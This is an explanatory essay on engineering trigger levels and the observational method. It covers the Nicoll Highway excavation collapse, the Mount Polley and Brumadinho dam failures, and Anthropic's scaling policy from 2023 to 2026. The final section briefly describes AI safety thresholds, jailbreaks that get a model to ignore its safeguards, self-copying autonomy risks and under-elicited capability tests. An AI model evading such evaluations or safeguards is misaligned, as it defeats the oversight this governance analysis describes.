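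The trench had plenty of instruments. Surveyors used inclinometers, tubes set in or just behind the walls, to measure the shape of each wall at one cross-section. Gauges on the struts there automatically measured the strut forces every hour. Richard Davies, a consultant whom LTA hired to investigate, told a meeting of British engineers in November 2006 that the collapse was probably one of the best documented ever, according to Tunnels and Tunnelling.

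### Two design errors

The first error was in the computer model. The designers used PLAXIS, a program that simulates the soil and the structure through each stage of digging. It offers two ways to set the strength of a clay that drains too slowly to lose water during the work. In Method B the engineer enters the strength directly, while in Method A the program calculates it from other properties and gives a value that is too high for soft clay of this kind. The designers followed the program's manual, which recommended Method A.

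Endicott puts the resulting error in strength at about 18 per cent. In any one stage of digging, the error lowered the calculated force on the wall by only about 4 per cent, but the effect built up. By the end, the predicted wall movement was about half what Method B would have given. Davies thought the error was nearer 50 per cent, but he and Endicott agree that the model underestimated the bending of the wall by a factor of about two. The designers therefore made the walls too weak, and the walls were almost certain to move more than predicted.

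The second error was in the joints between struts and walers, whose strength the designers overestimated. The builders then left out some of the splays, diagonal pieces that spread a strut's load over more of the waler, and this increased the load on the affected joints by about 30 per cent. The joints had about half the strength they needed.

In February 2004 walers buckled at a nearby section of the trench, and the engineers added pieces of steel channel to the joint as stiffeners. Laboratory tests after the collapse showed that the repaired joint was still not strong enough. It also failed in a brittle way, losing most of its strength soon after it began to yield. According to Davies, the inquiry thought that if the builders had kept the original plate stiffeners throughout, the failure would probably have been slower and confined to a small area.

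About three months before the collapse, a university professor looking at two other parts of the contract noticed the modelling error and said that the designers should have used Method B. LTA's senior technical staff agreed that the problem was severe. The designers defended Method A by pointing to wall movements measured during early stages of digging nearby, which they had misinterpreted, and senior managers took no action.

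### The movements and the relaxed alarms

Digging at the section that later collapsed began on 26 September 2003. *A Case Study of Observational Method for a Failed Geotechnical Excavation* (Iwasaki, 2011) derives a limit that might have been set there in advance. Laboratory tests suggest that the hardened soil could shorten by about 2 per cent before failing. A safety factor of two gives a limit of 1 per cent, or 20 cm across a trench 20 metres wide.

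Once the crew had installed the sixth level of struts, the walls had closed by exactly that much at the upper slab, 12 cm on the south side and 8 cm on the north, or 20 cm in total. Iwasaki thinks this was the time to consider countermeasures, such as more struts or more hardened soil. By the time the eighth level was in place, the walls had closed by 35 cm, near the failure strain. The tests he relies on date from 2008, so the engineers could not have used the results, but they could have commissioned their own tests.

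The south wall accounted for 25 of those 35 cm. Iwasaki argues that someone should have asked why the two walls were behaving differently. Davies describes a buried channel under the site, where the base of the soft clay dropped by about 10 metres from north to south. The designers had assumed in their calculations that both sides were the same.

According to Endicott, the engineers carried out a back-analysis when movement exceeded the alarm level. They reduced the strength of the soil in the model, which increased the pressure on the wall, until the largest calculated movement equalled the largest measured one. They then relaxed the alarm level. When movement exceeded the new level, they did the same. Neither back-analysis reproduced the curve of the wall, and both predicted higher strut forces while the measured forces were falling. Davies told the meeting that this had not been a proper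 process, because the engineers had only “tweaked parameters” in a model that was unsatisfactory to begin with.

Experience elsewhere on the contract made large movements seem tolerable. In a letter published by World Construction Network, Davies says that the parts of the walls below excavation level had moved 200 to 400 mm on other sections, and that crews had still finished the work without a collapse. He thought this had an important effect on the attitude of those involved. At the 2006 meeting, Duncan Nicholson of the consultancy Arup said that about 70 per cent of the 31 inclinometers along the excavation had read higher than predicted. When most instruments read higher than predicted and the excavation does not collapse, staff can easily stop treating a high reading as a warning.

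### Why matching one measurement misled

A much simplified wall shows the difficulty. Suppose that the soil pushes on it with a force of 100 tonnes. One strut resists with 5 tonnes for every millimetre the wall moves, and everything else that supports the wall adds another 5. The wall should then move 10 mm, with 50 tonnes in the strut. Surveyors instead measure 20 mm. At least two explanations fit that reading perfectly:

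| Case | Push from the soil | Wall movement | Force in the strut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 100 tonnes | 10 mm | 50 tonnes |
| Soil pushes twice as hard | 200 tonnes | 20 mm | 100 tonnes |
| Strut has stopped working | 100 tonnes | 20 mm | 0 tonnes |

An engineer can tell the last two cases apart by the force in the strut, but not by the movement alone. In one, the strut is working and the engineer needs to check whether it can carry 100 tonnes. In the other, the crew needs to repair or replace it.

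At Nicoll Highway the engineers twice chose the soil explanation, although the strut readings suggested a problem with the struts. A working strut behaves like a very stiff spring, so its force rises as the walls squeeze it. Endicott plotted force against wall movement for a strut at the seventh level. The walls kept closing, but the force barely changed in late March and fell during April. He concludes that a correct back-analysis, using the measured forces, would have revealed a problem with the struts.

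Bending stress depends on how sharply a wall curves, so the same maximum movement can be harmless or dangerous. For a shallow arc of length s that bulges by a distance d, the radius of curvature is roughly s² / 8d. A 200 mm bulge has a radius of 250 metres if it is spread over 20 metres of wall, but only about 63 metres if it is spread over 10. Endicott puts the elastic limit of this wall at a radius of about 200 metres. If bent more tightly than that, it would no longer spring back. He finds from the inclinometer readings that the wall had bent past this limit well before the collapse, but the alarm level was based only on the maximum movement.

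O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that movement limits for existing structures near a dig should be based on curvature or strain rather than an arbitrary total movement. They also warn that deriving the bending forces in a wall from site readings is not straightforward, which may be one reason engineers prefer the simpler measure of total movement.

Revising a trigger level can be reasonable, and AI developers revise their thresholds too. The engineers at Tottenham Court Road revised theirs after their wall moved less than predicted. At the Moorgate shaft, where one wall had moved more than predicted, the team looked for a physical cause and needed an independent checker's agreement. The Nicoll Highway design had no independent review. If engineers refit a model to each new reading and take the alarm level from that model, the alarm level will rise with the readings.

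### Alarms with no lower limit

The alarms on the struts had a different fault. They were meant to prevent overloading, so they responded only to high forces, starting at 50 per cent of the strut's design force, and a strut carrying too little load could not set one off.

Crews were supposed to jack each strut to 75 per cent of its design force as they installed it, so that it pushed on the wall from the start. Endicott reports that at the ninth level the load dropped within an hour to 20 per cent of that preload, or 15 per cent of the design force. Similar drops had occurred at the seventh level two months before the collapse and at the eighth level one month before. Readings at the ninth level never exceeded 35 per cent of the design force until just before the collapse. Together, the struts at all nine levels provided 67 per cent of the support the design required, and Endicott describes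 the wall as barely supported.

These percentages are uncertain. The Committee of Inquiry found that the strut readings, on which the contractor and LTA relied extensively, were erroneous, and that the people hired as specialists to take them lacked basic knowledge of the work. All parties at the inquiry later accepted the trends in the readings but not their magnitudes. The case for a lower limit still holds, because when a strut reads 15 per cent one hour after jacking, either it has gone slack or the gauge is wrong, and someone should have found out which. MIT News reports that the measured loads were smaller than expected and that the engineers were apparently unaware of the danger as a result.

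### 20 April 2004

By mid-April the trench was about 30 metres deep, with nine levels of struts in place. The contractor was trying to complete two months' work in one to meet a deadline for handing over the site. On the evening of 17 April, crews began breaking out the upper slab of hardened soil, which removed one of the supports for the walls.

At about eight in the morning on 20 April, site staff saw walers buckling at the ninth level. Shortly after nine, the joint at one strut on that level gave way sideways. The site engineer checked the computer, which showed strut forces below their alarm levels. Workers began filling the walers with concrete to strengthen them. The instruments first clearly showed trouble at 11 am, when the load at the ninth level had dropped and the load at the eighth had risen. The instrumented strut was about 12 metres from the one that had failed.

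An inclinometer reading at 1 pm showed that the south wall had moved more than 400 mm. Throughout the day, workers heard loud bangs from the steelwork. At about 3 pm the walers at the eighth level buckled, and managers ordered people out. The trench collapsed at about 3.30 pm.

The two walls met, and the highway beside them dropped by as much as 13 metres. Traffic lights further up the road had just turned green, so drivers had time to stop. Four people died, including an LTA technical officer. Rescuers recovered three of the bodies.

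In his letter to World Construction Network, Davies recalls a meeting at which all the experts agreed that no practical step could have averted the collapse once the joint had given way that morning. They also thought it reasonable to try to save the works, since nobody knew how soon the collapse would come. By then, a response would have taken longer than the time left, so preventing the collapse would have meant stopping the dig at one of the earlier alarms.

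### The inquiry

The committee that investigated the collapse held hearings from August 2004 to March 2005. It traced the collapse to the two design errors, blamed the builder and concluded that the collapse was preventable (Government of Singapore, *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse*, 2005).

The committee treated the two back-analyses as a significant cause in their own right. It wrote that back-analysis is a way of assessing safety and becomes “a treacherous contrivance” when it turns into curve fitting to justify more work. All the experts agreed that, given the second back-analysis, work in that area should not have continued. This finding rests on the movement of the wall, so it does not conflict with Davies's view that the strut readings, taken at face value, gave no early warning. The committee also found that surveyors had not taken daily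 inclinometer readings at key places during critical periods and that the contractor's interpretation of the data was perfunctory.

Nobody issued a stop-work order. The committee called this a critical failure and insisted that people on site must realistically be able to stop work. It assigned primary responsibility to LTA's most senior officer on the contract, who had overall control of the project. The contractor's deadline made stopping expensive, and no alarm level automatically halted the dig.

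Responsibilities also overlapped. LTA owned the project, provided the engineer who supervised it for the public, and housed the unit that enforced building control. One person was both project director and supervising engineer, so his duty to keep the work moving could conflict with his duty to stop it. The joint venture controlled the site and the design of the temporary works, parts of which it had passed to a consultant. The Committee of Inquiry wrote of a “critical decision-making gap” in its interim report. At Heathrow ten years earlier, the decision to stop had likewise fallen largely to a contractor that was behind schedule.

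### A dissenting view of the trigger

Not everyone accepted that the design errors made the collapse inevitable. According to the committee, the load on the struts grew as the dig went deeper until it equalled the strength of the joints. David Hight, an expert appointed by Nishimatsu, argued at the 2006 meeting that the readings did not show this. The joints at the ninth level had yielded when the dig passed below them, but the loads at the eighth and ninth levels then hardly changed until the collapse began. A yielded joint can go on carrying its load for some time, so in his view something else must have triggered the collapse.

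Hight proposed that the steel posts supporting the struts in the middle of the trench had moved up or down relative to the walls. This would have tilted the struts and forced the joints to fail sideways. He argued that this movement would explain the timing and speed of the collapse and how the steel had deformed. Davies interpreted the flat loads differently. He argued that the joints at the ninth level could take no more load, so the extra went to the eighth, where the struts were about 50 per cent stronger and held until the afternoon.

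Hight's client had an obvious interest in his conclusion, but the parties agreed on the trends he started from. If he was right, the critical observation was the vertical movement between posts and walls, so better alarms on wall movement or strut force might still have missed the immediate trigger. But those alarms would have given grounds for stopping work earlier.

Hight's computer model, which treated the hardened soil as brittle and allowed the wall to crack, matched both the wall movements and the trends in strut load. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* came reasonably close to both with a more advanced model of the clay and with laboratory tests that became available only after the inquiry. Requiring an explanation to match both kinds of measurement rules out many wrong ones, but more than one can remain.

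### Prosecutions and new rules

The committee recommended charges against Nishimatsu, three of its managers and the LTA engineer responsible for supervision. The maximum fine for the company was S$200,000 for each of two offences. Structure magazine reports that several of the parties were later charged in court.

Immediately after the collapse, LTA appointed independent checkers for all its temporary works, and Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) ordered a check on every use of PLAXIS. Under guidance from 2005, designers must give deep temporary works the same safety factors as permanent ones. LTA now requires them to consider the failure of a whole level of struts, and it sets alarm limits for each stage of digging instead of one limit for the whole job.

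LTA also hires the monitoring contractors itself, so they no longer work for the company whose work their readings might stop. Site staff must immediately report any reading above a trigger level to a committee that includes senior staff. LTA closed its building control unit, and BCA took over its work.

Endicott doubts that the industry has learned enough. In September 2007 an excavation in another city collapsed. It was also 30 metres deep, with ten levels of struts, and the joints between struts and walers had much the same weakness. Investigators lacked the evidence to fully establish the cause.

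### Two designs approved in advance

In 2019 Singapore introduced formal rules for the observational method in BCA's *Framework on Observational Method for the Design and Construction of ERSS Work*, which covers earth retaining and stabilising structures (ERSS). The framework requires engineers to prepare two designs before digging, one using cautious soil values and the other using most probable values. BCA approves both, and the crew starts with the cautious one. At a planned decision stage, the engineers may switch to the other, lighter design if the readings allow it.

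BCA gives an example in which the engineers hope to leave out a strut:

| Wall movement at the decision stage | Action |
|---|---|
| Less than 16 mm | Leave out the strut |
| 16 to 20 mm | The engineers decide |
| 20 to 35 mm | Install the strut and continue with the cautious design |
| 35 to 51 mm | Review the design and submit an amendment before digging further |

If the crew leaves out the strut and the wall later moves further than the lighter design predicts, the engineers must order the strut installed at once. The steel has to be close enough to deploy within a day, and the crew must not build anything in the meantime that would prevent a return to the cautious design. Surveyors read the inclinometers daily after the switch to the lighter design. A contractor cannot quietly relax the alarm levels, because they are part of the approved plans. The engineers must notify BCA if the wall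 moves beyond the limit of the cautious design.

The framework excludes slopes, walls with only one level of struts, and, in certain zones, walls whose foot does not reach stiff soil. Ishihara (2011), in *Collapse of Braced Excavation in Singapore*, names insufficient depth in firm ground as one possible cause at Nicoll Highway. The framework requires engineers to set levels for strut forces as well as wall movement, but its table of actions covers only readings that are too high, which leaves one of the faults of 2004 largely unaddressed.

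Use of the framework for struts has been modest. *Update on Implementation on OM in Singapore* (Poh, 2025) lists nine excavations, eight of which have recorded savings, totalling S$9.34 million. Seven of those eight concerned groundwater control. The other was a basement 7.5 metres deep, where the builder left out one of two levels of struts. The builder keeps the savings if the lighter design works, and otherwise pays for the extra monitoring and design. O'Brien and colleagues say that contractors often find this cost unpalatable because they may get nothing in return.

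Since late 2024 Singapore has also been trying the method on tunnels, letting crews run boring machines at a lower pressure against the ground. Designers calculate how long the tunnel face will stay stable, with a safety factor of at least two. If that might not be long enough at the slowest credible rate of progress, they must raise the pressure. If readings during the drive are worse than expected, the crew must return to full pressure.

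Poh chaired the committee that wrote the framework, and his figures cover only savings. Like the London accounts, they include no job where the crew had to fetch the stored steel.

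## Mount Polley and Brumadinho: dams that failed without warning

At Nicoll Highway the instruments recorded large movements, which the engineers explained away. But two mine dams, at Mount Polley in Canada in 2014 and near Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019, collapsed while their instruments showed nothing alarming. Mount Polley's designers had formally adopted the observational method but had not recognised how the dam could fail. The dam at Brumadinho was so brittle that its many instruments gave no useful warning.

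### Dams that grow with the mine

Tailings are the slurry of finely ground rock and water left after a mine has crushed its ore and extracted the metal. The operator usually pumps this slurry into a pond behind a dam. The mine produces tailings for as long as it runs, so the operator starts with a low dam and raises it in stages over the years, often using waste rock from the mine. This suits the observational method because engineers can check how the dam and the ground beneath it responded to one raise before deciding on the next.

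Mount Polley is a copper and gold mine in British Columbia. After its dam collapsed, the province and two First Nations appointed three engineers, the Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel, to find out why. According to their *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015), crews finished the starter dam in 1996 and were completing the ninth stage in August 2014. By then they had raised the dam by about 42 metres, and it ran for five kilometres around three sides of the pond. The Perimeter Embankment, the part that failed, had grown from a few metres high to almost 40.

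The designers adopted the observational method at the third stage, in about 2001. They planned to reassess each raise using inclinometers, which measure ground movement, and piezometers, which measure water pressure in the soil. This worked on the Main Embankment, another side of the dam. In 2009 an inclinometer there showed the foundation moving, the engineers enlarged a buttress (a bank of rock piled against the foot of the dam), and the movement stopped. The published London accounts include no case in which a bad reading led to extra support in time.

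### The clay under the embankment

Dam designers express their safety margin as a factor of safety, which is the strength available to resist sliding divided by the strength needed to keep the dam in place. At 1.0 the dam is about to slide. Mount Polley's designers aimed for at least 1.3 during operation and 1.5 after closure.

The answer is only as accurate as the strength used to calculate it, and the strength of clay depends on how fast it is loaded. When the load grows slowly, water seeps out from between the particles, they pack together, and the clay gets stronger. When the clay moves suddenly, the water has no time to escape. If the particles would otherwise pack closer, the trapped water carries some of the load, so the particles press on each other less firmly and the clay weakens. Engineers call this undrained failure.

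Clay that has already carried a heavy load, such as a glacier, is less prone to undrained failure because its particles are so tightly packed that they have to spread apart before they can slide. This benefit lasts only until a new load exceeds the greatest one the clay has carried before. The designers assumed that all the glacial clay at Mount Polley was this stiff. But as the dam grew, its load on the clay under the Perimeter Embankment exceeded that limit, and a layer 8 to 10 metres down became prone to undrained failure. An accurate test result from 1996 could have misled an engineer in 2014, because the dam had changed the ground.

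Nobody had mapped this layer under the embankment. The designers relied on only four drillholes deeper than eight metres, none of them in the area that failed. A groundwater well drilled in 1996 had struck softer clay 300 metres from the future breach. When the provincial mines ministry asked about it in 2005, Knight Piésold, then the design firm, replied that the clay was a discontinuous patch and would not affect the dam. AMEC, which took over the design in 2011, thought the well was too far from the dam to matter.

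A safety review in 2006 raised the possibility that old slip planes ran through the clay. AMEC drilled eleven holes in 2011, found no such planes and dropped the concern. Engineers calculated the factor of safety with an undrained strength only once, for the sixth stage. Knight Piésold took the result, 1.1, as further evidence that the dam would stand.

### A temporary slope that stayed

The original design called for a downstream slope of two metres horizontally for every metre of height. During the fifth stage, in 2006 and 2007, the mine could not deliver waste rock fast enough, so the crew built a steeper "interim" slope, planning to flatten it later. Each stage after that postponed the flattening. By 2014 the slope was 1.3 to 1, about as steep as loose rock will lie.

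The review panel calculated what this had done to the margin:

| Case | Factor of safety |
|---|---|
| Target during operation | 1.3 |
| Designers' 2013 figure for a section near the breach | 1.58 |
| Panel's figure for the dam at the end of the 2013 season | about 1.05 |
| At collapse | 1.0 |
| With the buttress planned for the next stage | 1.2 |
| With the wider crest and a 2-to-1 slope | 1.28 |

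The panel calculated its figures by back-analysis. It adjusted the assumed strength of the clay until the factor of safety for the collapsed dam was 1.0, then used that strength in the other cases. Fitting a model to a single measurement had misled the engineers at Nicoll Highway, but the panel had an independent check, because laboratory tests on samples of the clay gave much the same strength.

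The factor of safety is still probably not reliable to the second decimal place. When the panel repeated the calculation in three dimensions with the same strength, the factor rose to about 1.3, at which the dam should have stood. The panel's explanation was that the clay lost about half its strength once it began to move, which lowered the factor to about 1.1.

The slope was only part of the problem. An earlier 2-to-1 design with a different profile would have had a factor of safety of only 1.02 at the final height, and the panel called it "doomed to fail". The figure of 1.28 also depends on the wider crest, which would have put much more rock over the foot of the slope. The panel judged that the main cause was the design, which had overlooked the clay.

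### How the method became trial and error

On the evening of 3 August 2014, a mine worker at Mount Polley noted a good slope with no visible cracks. Shortly before midnight, someone drove along the crest, over the section that later failed, and noticed nothing unusual. The power went out at about 1.15 am, and at 2.05 am a worker found that the dam had breached. The crest had been only 2.3 metres above the water, and it had dropped by at least 3.3 metres. Roughly a third of the stored tailings escaped.

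The panel judged that overlooking undrained failure had "reduced the Observational Method to mere trial and error". The instruments were measuring other things, so their steady readings did not show how close the clay was to failing. Each time the dam was raised without failing, that seemed to confirm that it was performing as intended.

The observational method had also helped to justify a lower factor of safety. In 2012 a ministry official questioned whether 1.3 was enough for a dam with a full pond behind it, and accepted the figure because the piezometers had trigger levels. Those levels applied to the Main Embankment. AMEC had set none for the piezometers at the Perimeter Embankment, because the calculated factor of safety there was comfortable. The engineers had used the calculation to decide where to monitor closely, so the same mistake about the clay undermined both the design and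 the monitoring.

More instruments would have been hard to install and might not have helped. The slope was too steep for drilling rigs, and constant construction on the crest destroyed equipment, including 22 piezometers that crews accidentally wrecked in one stage. The nearest reliable inclinometer was about 300 metres from the breach. A piezometer can measure the pressure that sudden sliding creates only if it sits on the slip surface, and nobody knows beforehand where that surface will be.

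The review panel added that a timely warning would have achieved little, because the mine had no quick way to respond. It had struggled for years to find enough rock for buttresses. In terms of the margin rule, a response took months and collapse would follow a detectable change within hours at most, so the embankment needed its buttress whatever the readings were.

A third design firm, BGC, had just reached a similar view. In its report for the tenth stage, dated 25 July 2014, BGC quoted Peck on the need for a prepared action against every unfavourable finding, but acknowledged that if the clay was brittle, its strength would drop too fast for anyone to respond. BGC therefore required the dam to stand even with the clay at its weakest, and designed a buttress about eight metres high. BGC still misunderstood the clay, but the panel calculated that the buttress would have saved the dam. Construction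 was due to start in late 2014 or early 2015.

### Why more inspections would not have helped

The ministry carried out no geotechnical inspections at Mount Polley from 2009 to 2011, while the post of geotechnical manager was vacant. The panel concluded that this made no difference to the failure. Inspectors look for cracks, seepage and bulges, and there were none to find even on the evening before the dam failed.

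The ministry came closer to finding the danger by asking questions than it could have through inspections. Its staff asked about the soft clay in the well, strength tests and the low factor of safety. The designers had an answer each time, and the ministry had neither the staff nor the legal role to redo the design. Exposing the danger would have required more drilling and an undrained calculation.

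Engineers and Geoscientists BC, the professional regulator, later disciplined three AMEC engineers. *Mount Polley Investigation Concludes; Three Engineers Disciplined* states that the regulator neither alleged nor found that any of them caused the collapse. The regulator did fault the quality of the observation.

Todd Martin, the senior engineer in 2011 and 2012, admitted in Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Consent Order* (2022) that he should have recommended deep drilling beneath the embankment, which a crew could have done from the crest. Only one working piezometer lay under the embankment's footprint. He had also judged, partly from a site visit, that the ground under the embankment differed from the ground at the well with the soft clay, but he never recorded what he saw. Later engineers therefore could not check one of the reasons for disregarding the clay at that well, which was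 the best available clue.

His successor, Laura Fidel, had been a professional engineer for little more than two years. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2021) upheld charges that she visited the site only once in thirteen months, failed to get experienced engineers to visit and did not review seepage reports. It dismissed the charge that accepting the role was unprofessional, and found that her senior colleagues had severely let her down. One of them, Stephen Rice, was disciplined for letting her take the role.

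The committee also found that the mine relied mainly on inexperienced engineering students for monitoring, but the committee dismissed the charge that Fidel should have warned against this. Meanwhile, the mine regularly discussed engineering problems with BGC, its next design firm, and told AMEC less. Peck's method assumes that whoever interprets the readings knows the site and is kept informed about it. By 2013 that was no longer true at Mount Polley, so even if the dam had shown warning signs, they might have gone unnoticed.

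### Brumadinho: many instruments and no warning

The Brazilian company Vale owned Dam I, at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho. The dam collapsed at about 12.28 pm on 25 January 2019. CIM Magazine's *An unhappy anniversary* puts the death toll at 270.

The dam had grown in ten raises over 37 years by the upstream method, in which each new bank rests partly on the tailings behind the last one. Tailings therefore formed much of the structure. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, describe far better monitoring than at Mount Polley:

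| Instrument | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Survey markers on the crest | Movement of the top of the dam |
| Inclinometers | Movement inside it |
| Ground-based radar | Movement of the outer face |
| Piezometers | Water levels inside it |

The monitoring at Brumadinho detected no significant change before the collapse. Water levels were steady or slowly falling, and drone footage from seven days earlier showed no sign of distress. Analysts later examined satellite images and found that the face of the dam had been sinking by up to 36 millimetres a year, which is consistent with ordinary long-term settlement.

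The slope then collapsed in less than ten seconds, and three-quarters of the stored tailings poured out within five minutes. The cause was liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged material suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. The tailings were rich in iron, and rust had probably bonded the grains together. These bonds made the material stiff, so it hardly moved as stress built up, and brittle, so it lost its strength almost at once when they broke. The slanting piles under Peck's elevator B had hidden the danger in much the same way.

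A trigger level must lie between normal readings and the reading at failure, and at Dam I there was no usable gap between them. A movement alarm sensitive enough to respond to 36 millimetres a year would also go off at safe dams that were only settling, and an alarm on rising water pressure would not have gone off at all. An alarm triggered by the collapse would have given people below the dam seconds to escape, and engineers would have had no time to drain or buttress it.

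Stopping work did not make the Brumadinho dam safe. Vale had built no new raise since 2013 and had added no tailings since July 2016, but the tailings kept deforming very slowly under their own weight, a process called creep. Robertson and colleagues concluded that creep, together with a small loss of strength after heavy rain, caused the dam to fail. By contrast, when a crew stops digging a basement, the wall usually stops moving or slows down because the digging was causing the movement.

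Vale commissioned that investigation, but critics say there had been ample warning signs (Claims Journal, 2019). Brazil's mining agency had earlier found that Vale withheld information that could have prevented the disaster, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020). Prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and its German consultant, TÜV SÜD, with homicide.

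The two positions can be reconciled. Robertson and colleagues found no sign that collapse was imminent, but they describe evidence that the dam was in poor condition. Water had seeped from its face at times since the fourth raise. Drainage was inadequate, and an attempt to add deep drains in 2018 ended after an incident at the fifteenth drain. Field and laboratory tests before the collapse had shown that the tailings could suddenly lose strength. Vale could not have predicted from any reading when the dam would fail, but the test results, combined with the steep slope and high water level, gave it reason to strengthen the dam or move people out of its path years earlier.

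### Seven failures in 4,095 dam-years

After Mount Polley, the review panel added up the years that each tailings dam holding surface water in British Columbia had operated since 1969. It found seven failures in 4,095 dam-years, or about one failure a year for every 600 dams. At that rate, the province's 123 such dams would have roughly two failures every ten years. Because the rate is based on only seven failures, the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 300 to one in 1,500 by the usual statistical test. The rate also covers all such dams, whether or not their engineers used the observational method. Still, nobody has made even this kind of count for deep excavations.

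Safety rules for ordinary water dams often specify a tolerable level of risk. The panel refused to do this for tailings dams because it thought any tolerable failure rate, however small, would "institutionalize failure", and it set a target of zero. It estimated that protecting the whole group of dams would require cutting the failure rate at least a hundredfold. It did not believe that better practice alone could achieve this, because too many people had to do too many things right. It recommended reducing the number of dams that could fail by having new mines filter most of the water out of their tailings and stack them as a damp solid, or put them back underground. The panel admitted that cost was the main reason few mines did so, but argued that cost should not decide the matter.

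For existing dams, which would be hard to convert, it relied on better practice. Owners should assess every way a dam could fail, appoint independent reviewers, and declare "quantitative performance objectives", which are numerical limits that a regulator can check. These would cover trigger levels, the reliability of instruments, and routine matters such as the supply of rock for the next raise. An owner who later wanted to depart from a limit would have to justify the change. At Mount Polley, a rule like this might have forced a decision on the interim slope years earlier, but it would not have revealed the clay.

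### What the global standard requires

The Brumadinho failure led to an international standard. The UN Environment Programme, a mining industry council and an investors' group convened the review that produced it, according to Mining Weekly's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management puts communities at the forefront*. Global Tailings Review's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020) treats brittle and non-brittle failures differently. For non-brittle failures, operators must fully implement the observational method, with measurable objectives and a prepared response to any reading outside the expected range. The glossary cites Peck's lecture and emphasizes advance planning as much as the lecture does.

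The standard requires conservative design against brittle failure, "independent of trigger mechanisms". A trigger here is an event that sets off the collapse, such as rain or an earthquake, not a trigger level. A designer cannot argue that a brittle dam is safe because nothing is likely to disturb it. The dam has to stand even if the material loses its strength. This is stricter than Eurocode 7's new rule, which excludes the observational method in such cases but doesn't specify what to do instead.

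If the responsible engineer decides, after independent review, that upgrading an existing dam is not viable, the operator may instead reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Many of the dams most like Dam I are old, so the effect of the upgrade requirement depends heavily on how freely engineers use this exception.

The division also assumes that someone has correctly identified how the dam could fail. Bjelkevik (2020) warned in the consultation on the draft that the method works only as far as engineers have identified all the relevant failure modes and chosen suitable indicators for each. Under the final text, operators are told to address all potential failure modes, but they cannot address one they have not recognized. Mount Polley's engineers believed they were building on stiff, strong clay, so under the 2020 standard they could in good faith have classed the dam's potential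 failure as non-brittle and continued to use the observational method.

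## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to early 2026: thresholds in use

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published its scaling policy in September 2023. Unlike the tailings standard, which followed two disasters, the policy came before any AI model had caused harm on the scale it was meant to prevent. Anthropic (2023) describes this harm as catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

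### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful in practice. Claude 2, the current model, was here | Training to refuse harmful requests; security against opportunistic thieves |
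| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to extract dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before the company first trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic had to have the security measures in place before it trained a model at that level, and the remaining safeguards before anyone used the model. It classified a model by what it could do, even if it refused to do it, because a thief could train the refusals away. A model counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 per cent of what the model cost to train.

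Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if it became able to train a more dangerous model before it could meet the matching safeguards. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in its 2026 rewrite of the policy. The company had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, whereas nobody at Heathrow or Nicoll Highway had planned for the cost of stopping.

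Peck wanted a response planned for every foreseeable deviation before work began, but Anthropic promised only to stay one level ahead, which it described as "building the airplane while flying it". When it announced the policy, Anthropic said the ASL-4 safeguards might depend on then unsolved research problems.

### A buffer measured in computing power

Inclinometers can be read every day, but a thorough test of a model takes weeks, and the model may pass a threshold between tests. Anthropic tracked progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without improvements in technique. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern.

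This is the margin rule with multiplication instead of subtraction. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering one test, grows fourfold and triggers the next. It is then at four-sixths of the level of concern and can grow by another factor of 1.5 while the testers work. Anthropic later estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms 2.8-fold, or about 12-fold combined. At that pace, growth by a factor of 1.5 takes two months. Later versions of the policy allowed about one month for testing, so the buffer was large enough for that, provided it really was sixfold. It was never meant to cover the time needed to build missing safeguards, for which the company relied on the pause.

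The response to a triggered test depended on what the company found:

- If the safeguards for the next level existed, the company would activate them and continue training.
- If they did not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests, update the policy and carry on.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
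- If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

The policy also covered jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company would fix a dangerous one promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur, which gives a safety factor of two on the response time.

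### The 2024 compliance review

After a year the company reviewed how well it had followed its own policy. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
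- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, the testers had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

The three days hardly matter. Weak elicitation matters more, because it makes a model look less capable than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. The missing buffer is the most serious of the four. The company said nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. L − T in the margin rule was therefore unknown.

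Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month rule had pushed teams to test often when they should have tested thoroughly.

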